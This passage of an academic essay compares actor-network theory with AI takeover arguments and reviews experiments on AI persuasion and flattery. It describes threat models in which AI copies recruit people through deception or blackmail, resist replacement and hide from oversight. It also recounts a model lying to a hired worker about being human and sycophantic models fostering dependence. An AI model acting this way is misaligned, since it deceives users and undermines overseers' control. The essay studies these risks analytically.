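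This departs from Latour in two ways. He insisted that anyone who credits a thing with agency must point to observable traces of what it did, and a future has left none. The authors draw on Andrew Barry, who complained that Latour's rule makes researchers sceptical of any unrecorded force. They argue that present traces can imply a later program of action, and that people already behave as if they do. Investors pay for drugs that may never work, and regulators try to curb power that a company has not yet acquired. EDF's electric car would have been a good example, because EDF had Renault on the defensive for a time by describing a France that never came about.

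The other departure is ethical. The authors want researchers to ask whether a thing's growing influence serves the people and other beings around it, and they expect power-seeking to sometimes involve force, manipulation or deception. This differs sharply from the early Latour, for whom the winner was whoever had the most allies. It is closer to his later work, which, they point out, aimed to rank actors from the friendliest to the most hostile.

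Their account of chatbots begins with a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. On that rule, if one step up in intelligence takes ten times as much computing and data, two equal steps take a hundred times as much. Every chatbot is therefore inferior to a successor that needs data and data centres that don't exist yet. They add that models deteriorate when developers train them repeatedly on other models' output, so the successor will also need fresh human writing. Chatbots flatter their users, remember what they said and take on whatever name and voice they prefer, which attracts the people who supply that writing.

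Much of this is a fair description of the industry, but it is less clear that the chatbot is seeking power. The model a user talks to is normally a finished file, and the conversation doesn't add to it. The company stores the conversation, decides whether to train a new model on it, and sooner or later withdraws the old one. A process that regularly ends in the model's withdrawal would be an odd way for it to seek power. An actor-network theorist could answer that the actor is the product, which lasts through many versions as an army lasts through many soldiers. That is reasonable, but an actor that includes the product's past and future versions, its data centres and its investors is hard to tell apart from the company.

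### Missiles, draft laws and fax machines

The paper applies its definition well beyond chatbots. It suggests that in an arms race, missiles, tanks and warships agitate for more potency and authority. Regulations also seek power on this account, growing from recommendations into bills, laws and amended laws as legislators respond to what companies might do next. The definition therefore doesn't separate a chatbot from a missile or a regulation, and it isn't meant to, since the paper places chatbots on the same continuum as a hammer.

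The definition covers almost anything with enthusiastic backers, because it allows a thing to seek power in combination with others. For example, when generals, manufacturers and nervous neighbours push for a missile to have a longer range, their efforts count as the missile's, even though the missile itself has no wants.

In 1985, every business that bought a fax machine gave other businesses a reason to buy one, so the machine's influence over how people worked was likely to grow. By 2015, the same machine was in a cupboard, still working but with no prospect of gaining more influence. By the article's definition it had stopped seeking power, though none of its parts had changed. The definition measures how well placed a thing is to gain influence, which is useful to a historian or an investor but not to someone deciding whether a particular machine is safe to leave running overnight.

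The term is narrower in writing on AI risk. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom the *Thesis Eleven* article quotes, is concerned with systems that plan and understand their strategic position, which rules out missiles and draft laws. The article keeps the term but drops these conditions, including the planning that had worried people, because it regards talk of machine motives as a belief in the supernatural.

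Part of their case against machine motives is that language models are poor at original thought. They doubt that such models are well suited to solving open mathematical questions without human help. That doubt was already out of date when the article appeared, and over the rest of 2026 AI systems solved several more problems that had been open for decades.

The new proofs don't affect the definition of power-seeking, which applies even to missiles, and missiles can't prove theorems. They do weaken the paper's dismissal of takeover fears, which rested partly on the claim that an AI system couldn't carry a long and original piece of reasoning through to the end. The proofs show that one can. The dismissal also relies on a separate argument, that a model trained on human writing can produce threats and schemes without any motive, because its training text is full of both. The proofs don't refute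 this, since a system can find a proof without wanting anything beyond it. But the argument is less reassuring once a system can send email, because a blackmail letter derived entirely from detective novels will still reach the person it threatens.

### Pickering's line and machines that plan

Pickering wrote in 1993 that people aim at future states and things do not. The exceptions at the time were minor, such as chess programs, which looked several moves ahead but only in chess. Pickering also remarked that machines might help to write texts, but only humans read them. Neither statement holds for an AI agent, a system that can take instructions in ordinary language and carry them out over many steps.

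Suppose a charity asks an agent to move its donor records into a new database. The agent writes a plan for the database, which doesn't exist yet. It finds that the old records have dates in two formats, tries a conversion that scrambles some of them, restores the originals and tries another. Then it notices that a year's donations are missing and emails the treasurer to ask for the file. These are resistances and accommodations much like Glaser's. Nobody could explain the email without mentioning the finished database, and Pickering gave the same kind of reason for saying that Glaser had goals.

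The agent's goal can be its own even though the charity supplied it. If a goal counted only when it had no outside source, people wouldn't have goals of their own either. Glaser took his first goal from the cloud chamber, and Pickering admits that he has no principled explanation of why a scientist settles on one goal instead of another.

A more important difference is how long the goals last. Glaser's dislike of large teams stayed with him as he moved from cosmic rays to accelerators and then out of physics. The agent's interest in donor records would normally end with the job. Some AI systems may have aims that persist from one job to the next, or that survive an instruction to drop them, but we can't conclude this from their ability to plan. Pickering didn't need to separate the ability to plan from having lasting aims, because he studied people, who have both.

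Pickering's distinction therefore still marks a real difference, but it now separates some machines from others. Gas turbines, missiles and fax machines remain where he put them, while agents that plan belong with Glaser, at least for the length of a task. In *How social theory missed a Copernican moment with large language models*, Agirdag counts actor-network theory's idea of nonhuman agency among the concepts that could have helped people to anticipate and interpret these systems. That gives generalized symmetry too much credit, because it applied just as well to door-closers, so nobody could have used it to predict that language models would be different. Although Pickering introduced his asymmetry to separate humans from machines, it was more useful here because it specified what a machine would have to do to be classed with humans.

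The agent can also enroll people in the sense that Pickering thought required intentions. It defines the treasurer's problem by telling her that the new records will be useless without the missing year, and it offers her the role of supplying the file. She accepts that role if she sends the file. She would receive the same polite request whether the agent was working for the charity or had begun to collect financial records for its own purposes.

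## AI takeover arguments compared with the four moments of translation

The agent had a reason to ask the treasurer for the missing file, and she had a reason to send it. An AI system that gained power through people would need many exchanges like this, in which both sides have a reason to act. Writers on AI risk have explained at length why a system might want power, but most say less about why people would help it, which is what Callon's four moments of translation describe.

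### Why a sand counter might want power

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent system's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island, so its intelligence doesn't guarantee that it would care about people.

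The *instrumental convergence thesis* is Bostrom's case for expecting power-seeking. He lists five intermediate aims that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals are likely to share: staying in existence, keeping their final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. The sand counter needn't value its own survival to try to stay in existence, as long as it works out that the counting will stop if someone switches it off. Bostrom compares such aims to filing a tax return, which few people want to do but which keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

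Even an agent with a modest goal could seek a lot of resources. Bostrom imagines one that has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. But it would do this only if getting the extra resources didn't mean giving up anything it cared about. Bostrom's clearest cases concern an agent with no serious rivals, and he grants that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to keep expanding. The actors in Callon's and Latour's studies nearly always have rivals, so Bostrom's thesis is least certain in the situations that actor-network theory describes best.

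The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow later tested the thesis with decision theory, the mathematical study of rational choice, by supposing that an agent's desires are set at random. Gallow found that such an agent would tend to protect its desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open, but would have no general tendency to pursue the rest of Bostrom's list. Developers don't pick goals at random, so these tendencies could be stronger or weaker in a real system.

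People barely appear in Bostrom's argument. In one passage he notes that an agent might miss good deals if potential partners don't trust it, so it might adopt the goal of keeping its promises and let others verify that it has this goal. This is a small and unusual case of translation, because the actor doing the recruiting changes its own goals.

### Six premises and their odds

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned the worry into an argument with six premises and gave each a probability. The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably accurately what gaining and keeping power would allow them to do. The labels in the table come from David Thorstad, who criticises the argument in *What power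 seeking theorems do not show*.

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability in 2021, if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| Possibility: by 2070, people can build such systems at a cost they can afford | 65% |
| Incentives: people have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
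| Power-seeking: some systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| Catastrophe: that loss drastically worsens humanity's future | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called them rough and subjective, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

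Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from ordinary malfunction with the example of an AI system that runs an electricity grid. In certain storms, the system sends power only to town A, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could do serious harm, but the system isn't trying to stop anyone from fixing the fault. It would be far more dangerous if it broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it.

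Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Training might produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power. He also answers the objection that many people show little interest in power. Most would not devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, he says, but they would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If he is right, how much power an agent seeks depends heavily on how much effort and sacrifice it takes to get. Much of that effort goes into getting other people to cooperate.

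Cooperation matters most in the fifth premise, which is about whether the systems succeed. Carlsmith gave it a 40% probability, so he thought it more likely than not that people would contain even systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage. A system could get people to work for it through payment, promises, persuasion or threats. It could also lobby for weaker laws or back a political candidate. Carlsmith expects a system to control automated factories and weapons more easily than ones that need human workers, which fits the earlier arithmetic about replacing people with devices. He adds that a system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, such as providing goods and services that people want.

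He explains most fully why people would cooperate when he asks why anyone would use such a system. He imagines highly intelligent chimpanzees that would seize power given a good opportunity, but that can also design vaccines, win elections and make fortunes. Some people would use them despite the danger, and those who refused would fall behind their competitors. Nobody in this story has to believe a lie. The voters, patients and shareholders already have problems that the chimpanzees can solve, so the chimpanzees needn't do much problematization.

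### Several hundred million workers

Holden Karnofsky set out to show that AI systems could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The owner could afterwards use the same amount of computing to run copies:

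10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The number of copies depends entirely on the ratio between the computing used for training and the computing needed to run each copy. If training took a hundredth as much computing and each copy needed the same amount to run, there would be only about three million copies. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, also expects millions. He thinks each copy could work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, though waiting for physical processes might slow it down. At those speeds, three million copies could do the thinking of 30 to 300 million people.

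Karnofsky asks readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and then argues that the systems could do it. His essay therefore supports Carlsmith's fifth premise but not the premises about what the systems would want.

In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run most of the AI copies because doing so is profitable. The copies mostly behave well while their numbers grow, waiting for a good moment to revolt. They also need somewhere to operate that nobody can shut down, which human allies provide by renting property and servers in their own names. The copies might recruit these people through deception, blackmail, or sincere promises to treat them well after the takeover.

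Karnofsky lists methods but says little about when they would work. A man who rents a warehouse because an AI system is blackmailing him has a strong reason to go to the police. To predict whether he will, it would help to know who else he listens to, what he thinks the police would do, and whether the system can keep him from talking to them. Callon's idea of interessement helps identify these questions, though it doesn't supply the answers.

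### What "capable" includes

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat why AI systems might seek power and why they might obtain it as separate questions. Actor-network theory is mainly relevant to the second.

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025) begins with a case in which an AI system got help from a person. In early 2023 the system needed to solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and it hired a worker through TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the system said it was a person with poor eyesight. The worker solved the puzzle and got a 10% tip. TaskRabbit had already done most of the enrolling, since the worker did odd jobs for strangers through its website, which found him customers and handled their payments.

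Leonard Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) covers this kind of detail only briefly. Dung argues that it will probably be possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, that competition will lead people to build it, and that making it share human aims looks very hard. He adds that disempowering humanity would help it achieve many of the other aims it might have. He concludes that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity and tries to, it will succeed.

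If "capable" includes how workers, firms and armies would respond, then the last step is nearly true by definition. But Dung supports the first premise with the abilities that AI systems already have and the speed at which these are improving. That evidence is only about the systems, so it doesn't show how workers, firms and armies would respond to them.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) found the same gap across much of the academic literature. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, and almost none discussed the material, economic and institutional conditions that AI depends on, such as chips, investment and server farms. Most presented AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities keep rising.

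The criticism by Bareis and colleagues is fair to Dung's argument, which they discuss, but less fair to the wider debate, because their sample leaves out blogs and other work that journals haven't reviewed. Karnofsky and Carlsmith both write about servers, hired labour and the cost of computing. Bareis and colleagues also go too far when they conclude that these futures are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible ones. An argument that ignores the supply of chips is incomplete, but its conclusion may still be true.

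### An invented example: forty city offices

In a hypothetical city, 40 offices, including libraries, school kitchens and road depots, each buy their own supplies. The purchasing manager gives them an AI assistant that compares prices, drafts orders and chases deliveries. It isn't yet clear whether the assistant has any other aim.

**Problematization.** Before the assistant came, the libraries complained about late deliveries, the kitchens about prices and the road depots about audits. The assistant now sends each office a monthly report. By spring, in every report, it blames the office's troubles on 40 offices ordering separately and recommends sending all orders through the assistant. An investigator could compare these reports with the complaints that the offices wrote a year earlier. Any office head could reject the diagnosis. The head librarian, for example, may know that her books arrive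 late because the lorry can't turn round in the yard.

**Interessement.** The assistant offers to take suppliers' phone calls, and the clerks gladly agree. It also stores each office's order history in a format that no other product can read. The investigator would count the direct calls between clerks and suppliers, which might fall from 900 a month to 60, and try moving one office's records to a rival product. The city's computer staff could insist on an open format. A supplier could refuse to deal with a machine, and a clerk could keep the paper merchant's phone number.

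**Enrollment.** All 40 offices have the software, but this doesn't show that the people involved have accepted their roles. The clerks are supposed to check the assistant's suggestions, the suppliers to quote prices in its format, and the auditors to accept its log as proof that someone compared three offers. The investigator would measure how long clerks look at an order before approving it and how often they change anything. If a typical approval takes four seconds, the clerks are signing orders without checking them. A kitchen manager could refuse the role by continuing to order fish by phone. A road depot worker might find that the assistant never offers gloves in small sizes, and order them as medical supplies instead. She would still appear in the usage figures as a satisfied user, much as Susan Leigh Star did in McDonald's sales figures.

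**Mobilization.** In the autumn a council committee considers raising the limit on orders the assistant can place without a clerk's approval from £500 to £5,000. The assistant drafts the briefing and writes that the offices support the change. Its evidence is that 26 offices clicked a button marked "satisfied"; another 14 didn't answer. An investigator could trace the claim back to those clicks, as Callon traced the scallops' supposed agreement back to about a hundred larvae. The committee could refuse, and any office head could come to the meeting and object that nobody had asked her. The committee agrees to the change, and the finance department then sets its payment system to reject any invoice without a number from the assistant, which makes the assistant an obligatory passage point.

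**Dissidence.** In January the assistant moves the school kitchens to a cheaper supplier, which fails to deliver for three days. Six kitchens go back to their old supplier and pay in cash. Machines could also be dissidents, if an update made the payment system reject the assistant's numbers.

Everything the assistant did before the kitchens' revolt is consistent both with having no wider aim and with trying to make itself impossible to remove. As with the seat-belt sensor, the investigator would learn more from how it responded to being bypassed. It might simply record six offices as inactive. But if it wrote to the head teachers, without being asked, to warn them about the hygiene risks of cash purchases, the investigator would have reason to look for an aim. Even then, the aim might be the vendor's, especially if the vendor earned a fee on every order. To find out, the investigator could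 run a test copy with no fee and no instruction to win customers back.

The word "takeover" also does not make clear who is losing. *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes AI systems gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what must be true for the first to lead to the second. For most of the year, the assistant's influence grew and the offices also got more of what they wanted. That changed with the payment rule. It probably looked like the least important event in the story at the time, but it meant that an office that wanted to leave could no longer pay its suppliers in the normal way.

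### Where the predictions differ

The predictions in the table are inferences from what writers on AI risk and actor-network theorists say in general, since neither group makes predictions about a case like this one.

| Question | Arguments about power-seeking | Actor-network theory |
|---|---|---|
| Can influence grow without a goal? | Yes, but a power-seeking system's influence should keep growing after it stops being useful to anyone else | Yes, and a goal isn't needed to explain the growth |
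| What does influence track? | Capability, which a system can use to gain access and allies | The number and durability of the system's attachments |
| What happens when a key ally leaves? | The system finds another, or has one ready | Its influence shrinks, unless something durable takes the ally's place |
| Does copying one model remove the risk of betrayal? | Mostly, if the copies share a goal | Only in part, because each copy still works through other people and things |

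Some writers on AI risk also describe influence without a goal, so the first question doesn't divide the two groups neatly. One example is *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues. As *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* summarises their view, the economy, the state and culture could come to need people less and less, and drift away from human interests. The passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that this could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking". *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) comes closer to actor-network theory. It treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It does so because of what the systems do, not because of any view about their inner nature.

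Growth unrelated to the assistant's job would point to a goal. If it spread only to offices where it saved money, the savings would be enough to explain this. Power-seeking would become a much better explanation if the assistant started asking for personnel files and an account with a computing company abroad, since neither helps with buying paper.

The city could test the second prediction by giving 20 offices a far more capable model, leaving the old one in the other 20, and keeping the permissions and payment rules the same. An actor-network theorist would expect the two models to have similar influence a year later. If the stronger model was making many more of the decisions by then, capability would matter in its own right. It would be harder to say why, because office heads tend to hand more work to whatever does it well. Carlsmith would probably expect both capability and the rules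 to matter, since he thinks success depends on a system's abilities and on the constraints and opposition it faces.

The third prediction becomes clearer if the purchasing manager resigns and her successor wants to cancel the contract. The payment rule might keep the assistant in use for a while. But the city might also keep the rule and buy a rival's assistant, as MAN kept developing the diesel engine without Diesel. In actor-network theory, an arrangement can outlive the actor who started it. A power-seeking system would try to prevent its own replacement. It would already have befriended the likely successor, made its records hard to transfer, or stored a copy of itself somewhere else. The city could look for such preparations before anybody resigned.

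An AI system differs most from the princes in the earlier case studies in that it can be copied, and its copies all have the same training. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to copy itself may care less about whether any one copy survives than about whether its goals do.

Copies of an AI system with the same training don't always share a goal. In a cold January, a copy buying road salt for the northern depot and a copy buying it for the southern depot will bid against each other. They would be allies only if they shared a goal beyond supplying their own depots.

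Even if the copies were perfectly loyal, a clerk could still report them. Suppose all 40 copies are hiding something, and each of the 40 clerks independently has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. If the city lets the assistant order without approval in 30 of the offices, only ten clerks are left to notice, and the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The secret is safer, though the copies are no more loyal, because the council has removed most of the people who could have reported it.

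### How few allies would be enough

Someone who worries about AI takeover could answer that the city is the wrong place to look, because a capable enough system wouldn't have to win over 40 offices. It might need only a few people to rent a building and some servers, as in Karnofsky's essay, and once it had robots it might not need even them. Fenwick and Qureshi point out that humans don't negotiate with wild animals before destroying their habitats. If the most dangerous system is one that can do without most people's consent, then a theory built from studies of how actors win consent would misdirect investigators.

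Latour and Callon counted violence as a form of translation, so the theory covers force in principle, but a definition that broad doesn't help anyone defend against force. The better reply for an actor-network theorist is that force depends on supplies. Carlsmith accepts much of this, noting that a chip factory costs billions of dollars, some research needs laboratories and physical experiments, and large installations are hard to hide. Thorstad, in work that Bareis and colleagues discuss, argues that any way of improving AI will eventually run into resource constraints and the laws of physics.

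A rough calculation with Karnofsky's figures shows how much this limits a hidden system. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, enough to run ten copies of the system, and draws a kilowatt, including cooling. Ten thousand copies would then need one megawatt, which an industrial building could draw without seeming unusual. Three hundred million copies would need 30 gigawatts, about as much electricity as Great Britain uses on average. With chips like these, an enormous group of copies couldn't stay hidden.

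More efficient chips would change the numbers. In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the copies would work openly in companies' own data centres, and the companies would pay for the electricity because they believed the copies were working for them. That would also solve the supply problem, and the system would need few conspirators, but it would have to enrol a large part of the economy as customers.

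Customers and power-station engineers could stop such a system only if they knew what it was doing and acted before it could replace them. An electricity company that learned about the hidden building could disconnect it in a minute. Deciding to disconnect the companies' data centres would take longer, because that would also stop the school kitchens' orders, and the engineers would want to know who had authorised it.

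## Experiments on AI systems that influence people

The number of people an AI system could enroll depends partly on how well it can persuade them, which researchers can measure in controlled experiments. They randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or to something else, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. The case studies lacked such a comparison. But most experiments observe people for only a few minutes, so they may not show whether an alliance will last. Callon's scallop alliance looked complete in November 1974 but later collapsed.

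### Chatbots against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a model or a human who argued for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a model or a human. A control group instead chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

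The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. To encourage them to do well, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

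| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models had the advantage of writing far more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

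Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive each group was. The average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. When more of the claims were false, people were hardly any more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. These results don't prove that the claims persuaded people, because the limit also changed the length and speed of the messages. But they do suggest that the models won by supplying more material than anyone could check in 15 minutes, without any special insight into the person they were talking to.

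In the theory's terms, these conversations come closest to interessement, since the model puts arguments between a person and other views. But nobody else was competing for the person during those 14 minutes, whereas the biologists' mesh bags had to keep out starfish.

After the experiments ended, participants were again exposed to rival influences, and most of the models' effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did so. The effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero, so the models' influence lasted a little better than the humans'.

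### Donations and signatures

The fourth experiment tested whether people would give up money, not just agree with a proposal. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some first talked to a model, Claude Opus 4.6, and others to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence.

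The canvassers were typing to strangers, which is presumably not how they learned their trade, and they couldn't paste in prepared text. Still, the participants gave away real money, and those who donated accepted a small role as well as an argument. The researchers offered the same people another pound about four and a half months later to see whether they would keep to that role. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much the participants gave this time. A real charity would have written to them in the meantime, so the result shows only that a single conversation didn't create lasting supporters.

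*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two earlier experiments, by a partly overlapping team, on whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. The team assigned each of 14,779 British adults to one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After an average of seven minutes with a persuasive model, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second. To sign, they had to go to another website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

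Participants in these experiments could keep a donation with the petition's sponsor or switch it to another charity. Those who had talked to the persuasive model were 11.3 points more likely to keep it with the sponsor in the first experiment and 6.1 points more likely in the second. This is the closest these studies come to testing whether people turn away a competitor, but the other charity was a weak rival because it was only an option on a screen and nobody argued for it.

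The researchers also asked people to click up to 100 times to raise more money. The model's persuasion added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out a petition about child poverty. Although people would sign petitions, there was little evidence that they would also do work.

A model that changed more minds did not get more signatures. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the effect on people's support for a petition had almost no correlation with the effect on signing it. In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst way to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised signing by 23.7 points.

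Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. *Enrollment* in Callon's sense is closer to signing than to agreeing, so an AI system looking for allies might do best to leave its opponents alone and give its sympathisers something to do. The woman who wanted a barrier across her road did this when she asked worried parents to count cars.

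### Loosening one tie without making another

In interessement, a chatbot may be better at weakening people's existing ties than at creating new ones. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a model to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations meant to weaken those views made people less confident in them for up to 21 days, but the conversations meant to strengthen them did not make people more confident.

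This fits the petition results better than it first appears to. A supporter of nuclear disarmament who signs after seven minutes with a chatbot may be no surer about disarmament than before. The chatbot may only have got them to do something they had been meaning to do.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested something closer to mobilization. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model persuaded people in both directions, and they trusted the AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But when the researchers asked them to write a mock social media post, those the model had persuaded towards the conspiracy wrote much the same posts as before, while those who had heard the case against it wrote noticeably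 more accurate ones.

So people came to believe something but did not pass it on, perhaps because they were embarrassed or not yet sure enough to say it in front of others. A later correction also reversed the effect on belief, so the model lost its influence once a competitor offered better evidence. A mock post is a poor substitute for a real one, but it gives some indication of whether people will repeat a claim in public, which a change on an opinion scale does not. This matters because a spokesman needs followers who repeat what he says, or who at least don't contradict him in public.

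### Getting people to listen

Experimenters pay participants to read what a chatbot writes, but outside the laboratory a persuader has to get people's attention some other way. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) considers it harder to get people's attention than to persuade them. Simon cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per voter won, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. This saving is useful to a campaign but hardly gives it a new kind of power.

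*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives figures from one American campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message before the 2026 midterm elections. Only 1.7% of the voters replied, and between a tenth and a fifth of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At that reply rate, texting 100,000 people would produce 1,700 replies. If the chatbot raised support by 21 percentage points among everyone who replied, which is a generous assumption, it would win about 360 people, or fewer than four in every thousand it texted.

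Tadepalli also points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising in those elections and did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because an advertisement isn't a conversation and a party can lose for many reasons even if its advertising helps a little.

The 21 points come from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), an experiment that dealt directly with attention. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group's chatbot secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which it argued openly.

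Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. When people were simply asked whether they were for or against the policy, the hidden argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments with assigned conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument.

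Participants in the first group had a chatbot available for two months, but access to people evidently doesn't guarantee their attention to a particular argument. Someone who wants a recipe or a covering letter gives a chatbot few openings to discuss economic policy. The small effect therefore doesn't show that hidden argument is weak when people encounter it. A chatbot that could choose the subject might be considerably more persuasive.

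In some jobs, an AI system can count on people's attention because they have to go through it to do their work. Actor-network theory calls this position an obligatory passage point. The purchasing assistant in the invented city, which handles employees' invoices, could put its case in a monthly report that the office heads had to read. The text-message campaign, by contrast, depended on people answering a text from a stranger. The theory would therefore predict much larger effects in workplaces than in political campaigns. Experimenters could test this by putting the same argument into a voluntary chat and into a report that people need for their work.

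People can also resist a chatbot more easily if they know its purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures on 60 British policy questions on which AI had proved persuasive. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI made little difference. Telling them that it intended to persuade them, and what its instructions were, reduced its effect on all 60 questions. In Callon's vocabulary, this warning told people on whose behalf the spokesman was speaking. The result is compatible with the success of open argument in the eight-week experiment, because an open argument can be effective by getting so much of its content to the listener, and a warning can still make the listener discount that content.

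### Flattery

Being pleasant to people could help an AI system keep them as allies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than the humans did. The researchers also used posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases.

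They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering model, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more, by 6% to 9% depending on the measure, and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

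The quarrel involves a chatbot, a user, and a third person such as the user's sister or flatmate, which makes this a better test of interessement than a debate about policy. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The model weakened the user's tie to that person largely by leaving them out of the conversation, without having to criticise them. When participants wrote letters to the other person, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

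In another of the experiments, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they came from a human. The participants who were told that they came from an AI trusted the source less, but the flattery changed their judgment by about as much, so their lower trust did not protect them.

There was no neutral model for comparison. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Some people may therefore have preferred to return to the flattering model because the critical one put them off, which could account for part of the 13%. The figure also describes only what people said they would do. Nobody recorded whether they came back or stopped asking their friends for advice. Some users have gone further and campaigned to keep a particular model in service, but an experiment lasting one conversation can't show how people reach that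 point.

Cheng and colleagues observe that developers train models partly on users' immediate satisfaction and that people like to hear they are right. Flattery brings customers back, so the company has little reason to stop it. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the flattering model wanted the user's loyalty, and actor-network theory allows influence to grow without such an aim. An AI system that did have its own aims would gain the same influence without doing anything unusual.

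### The blackmail test

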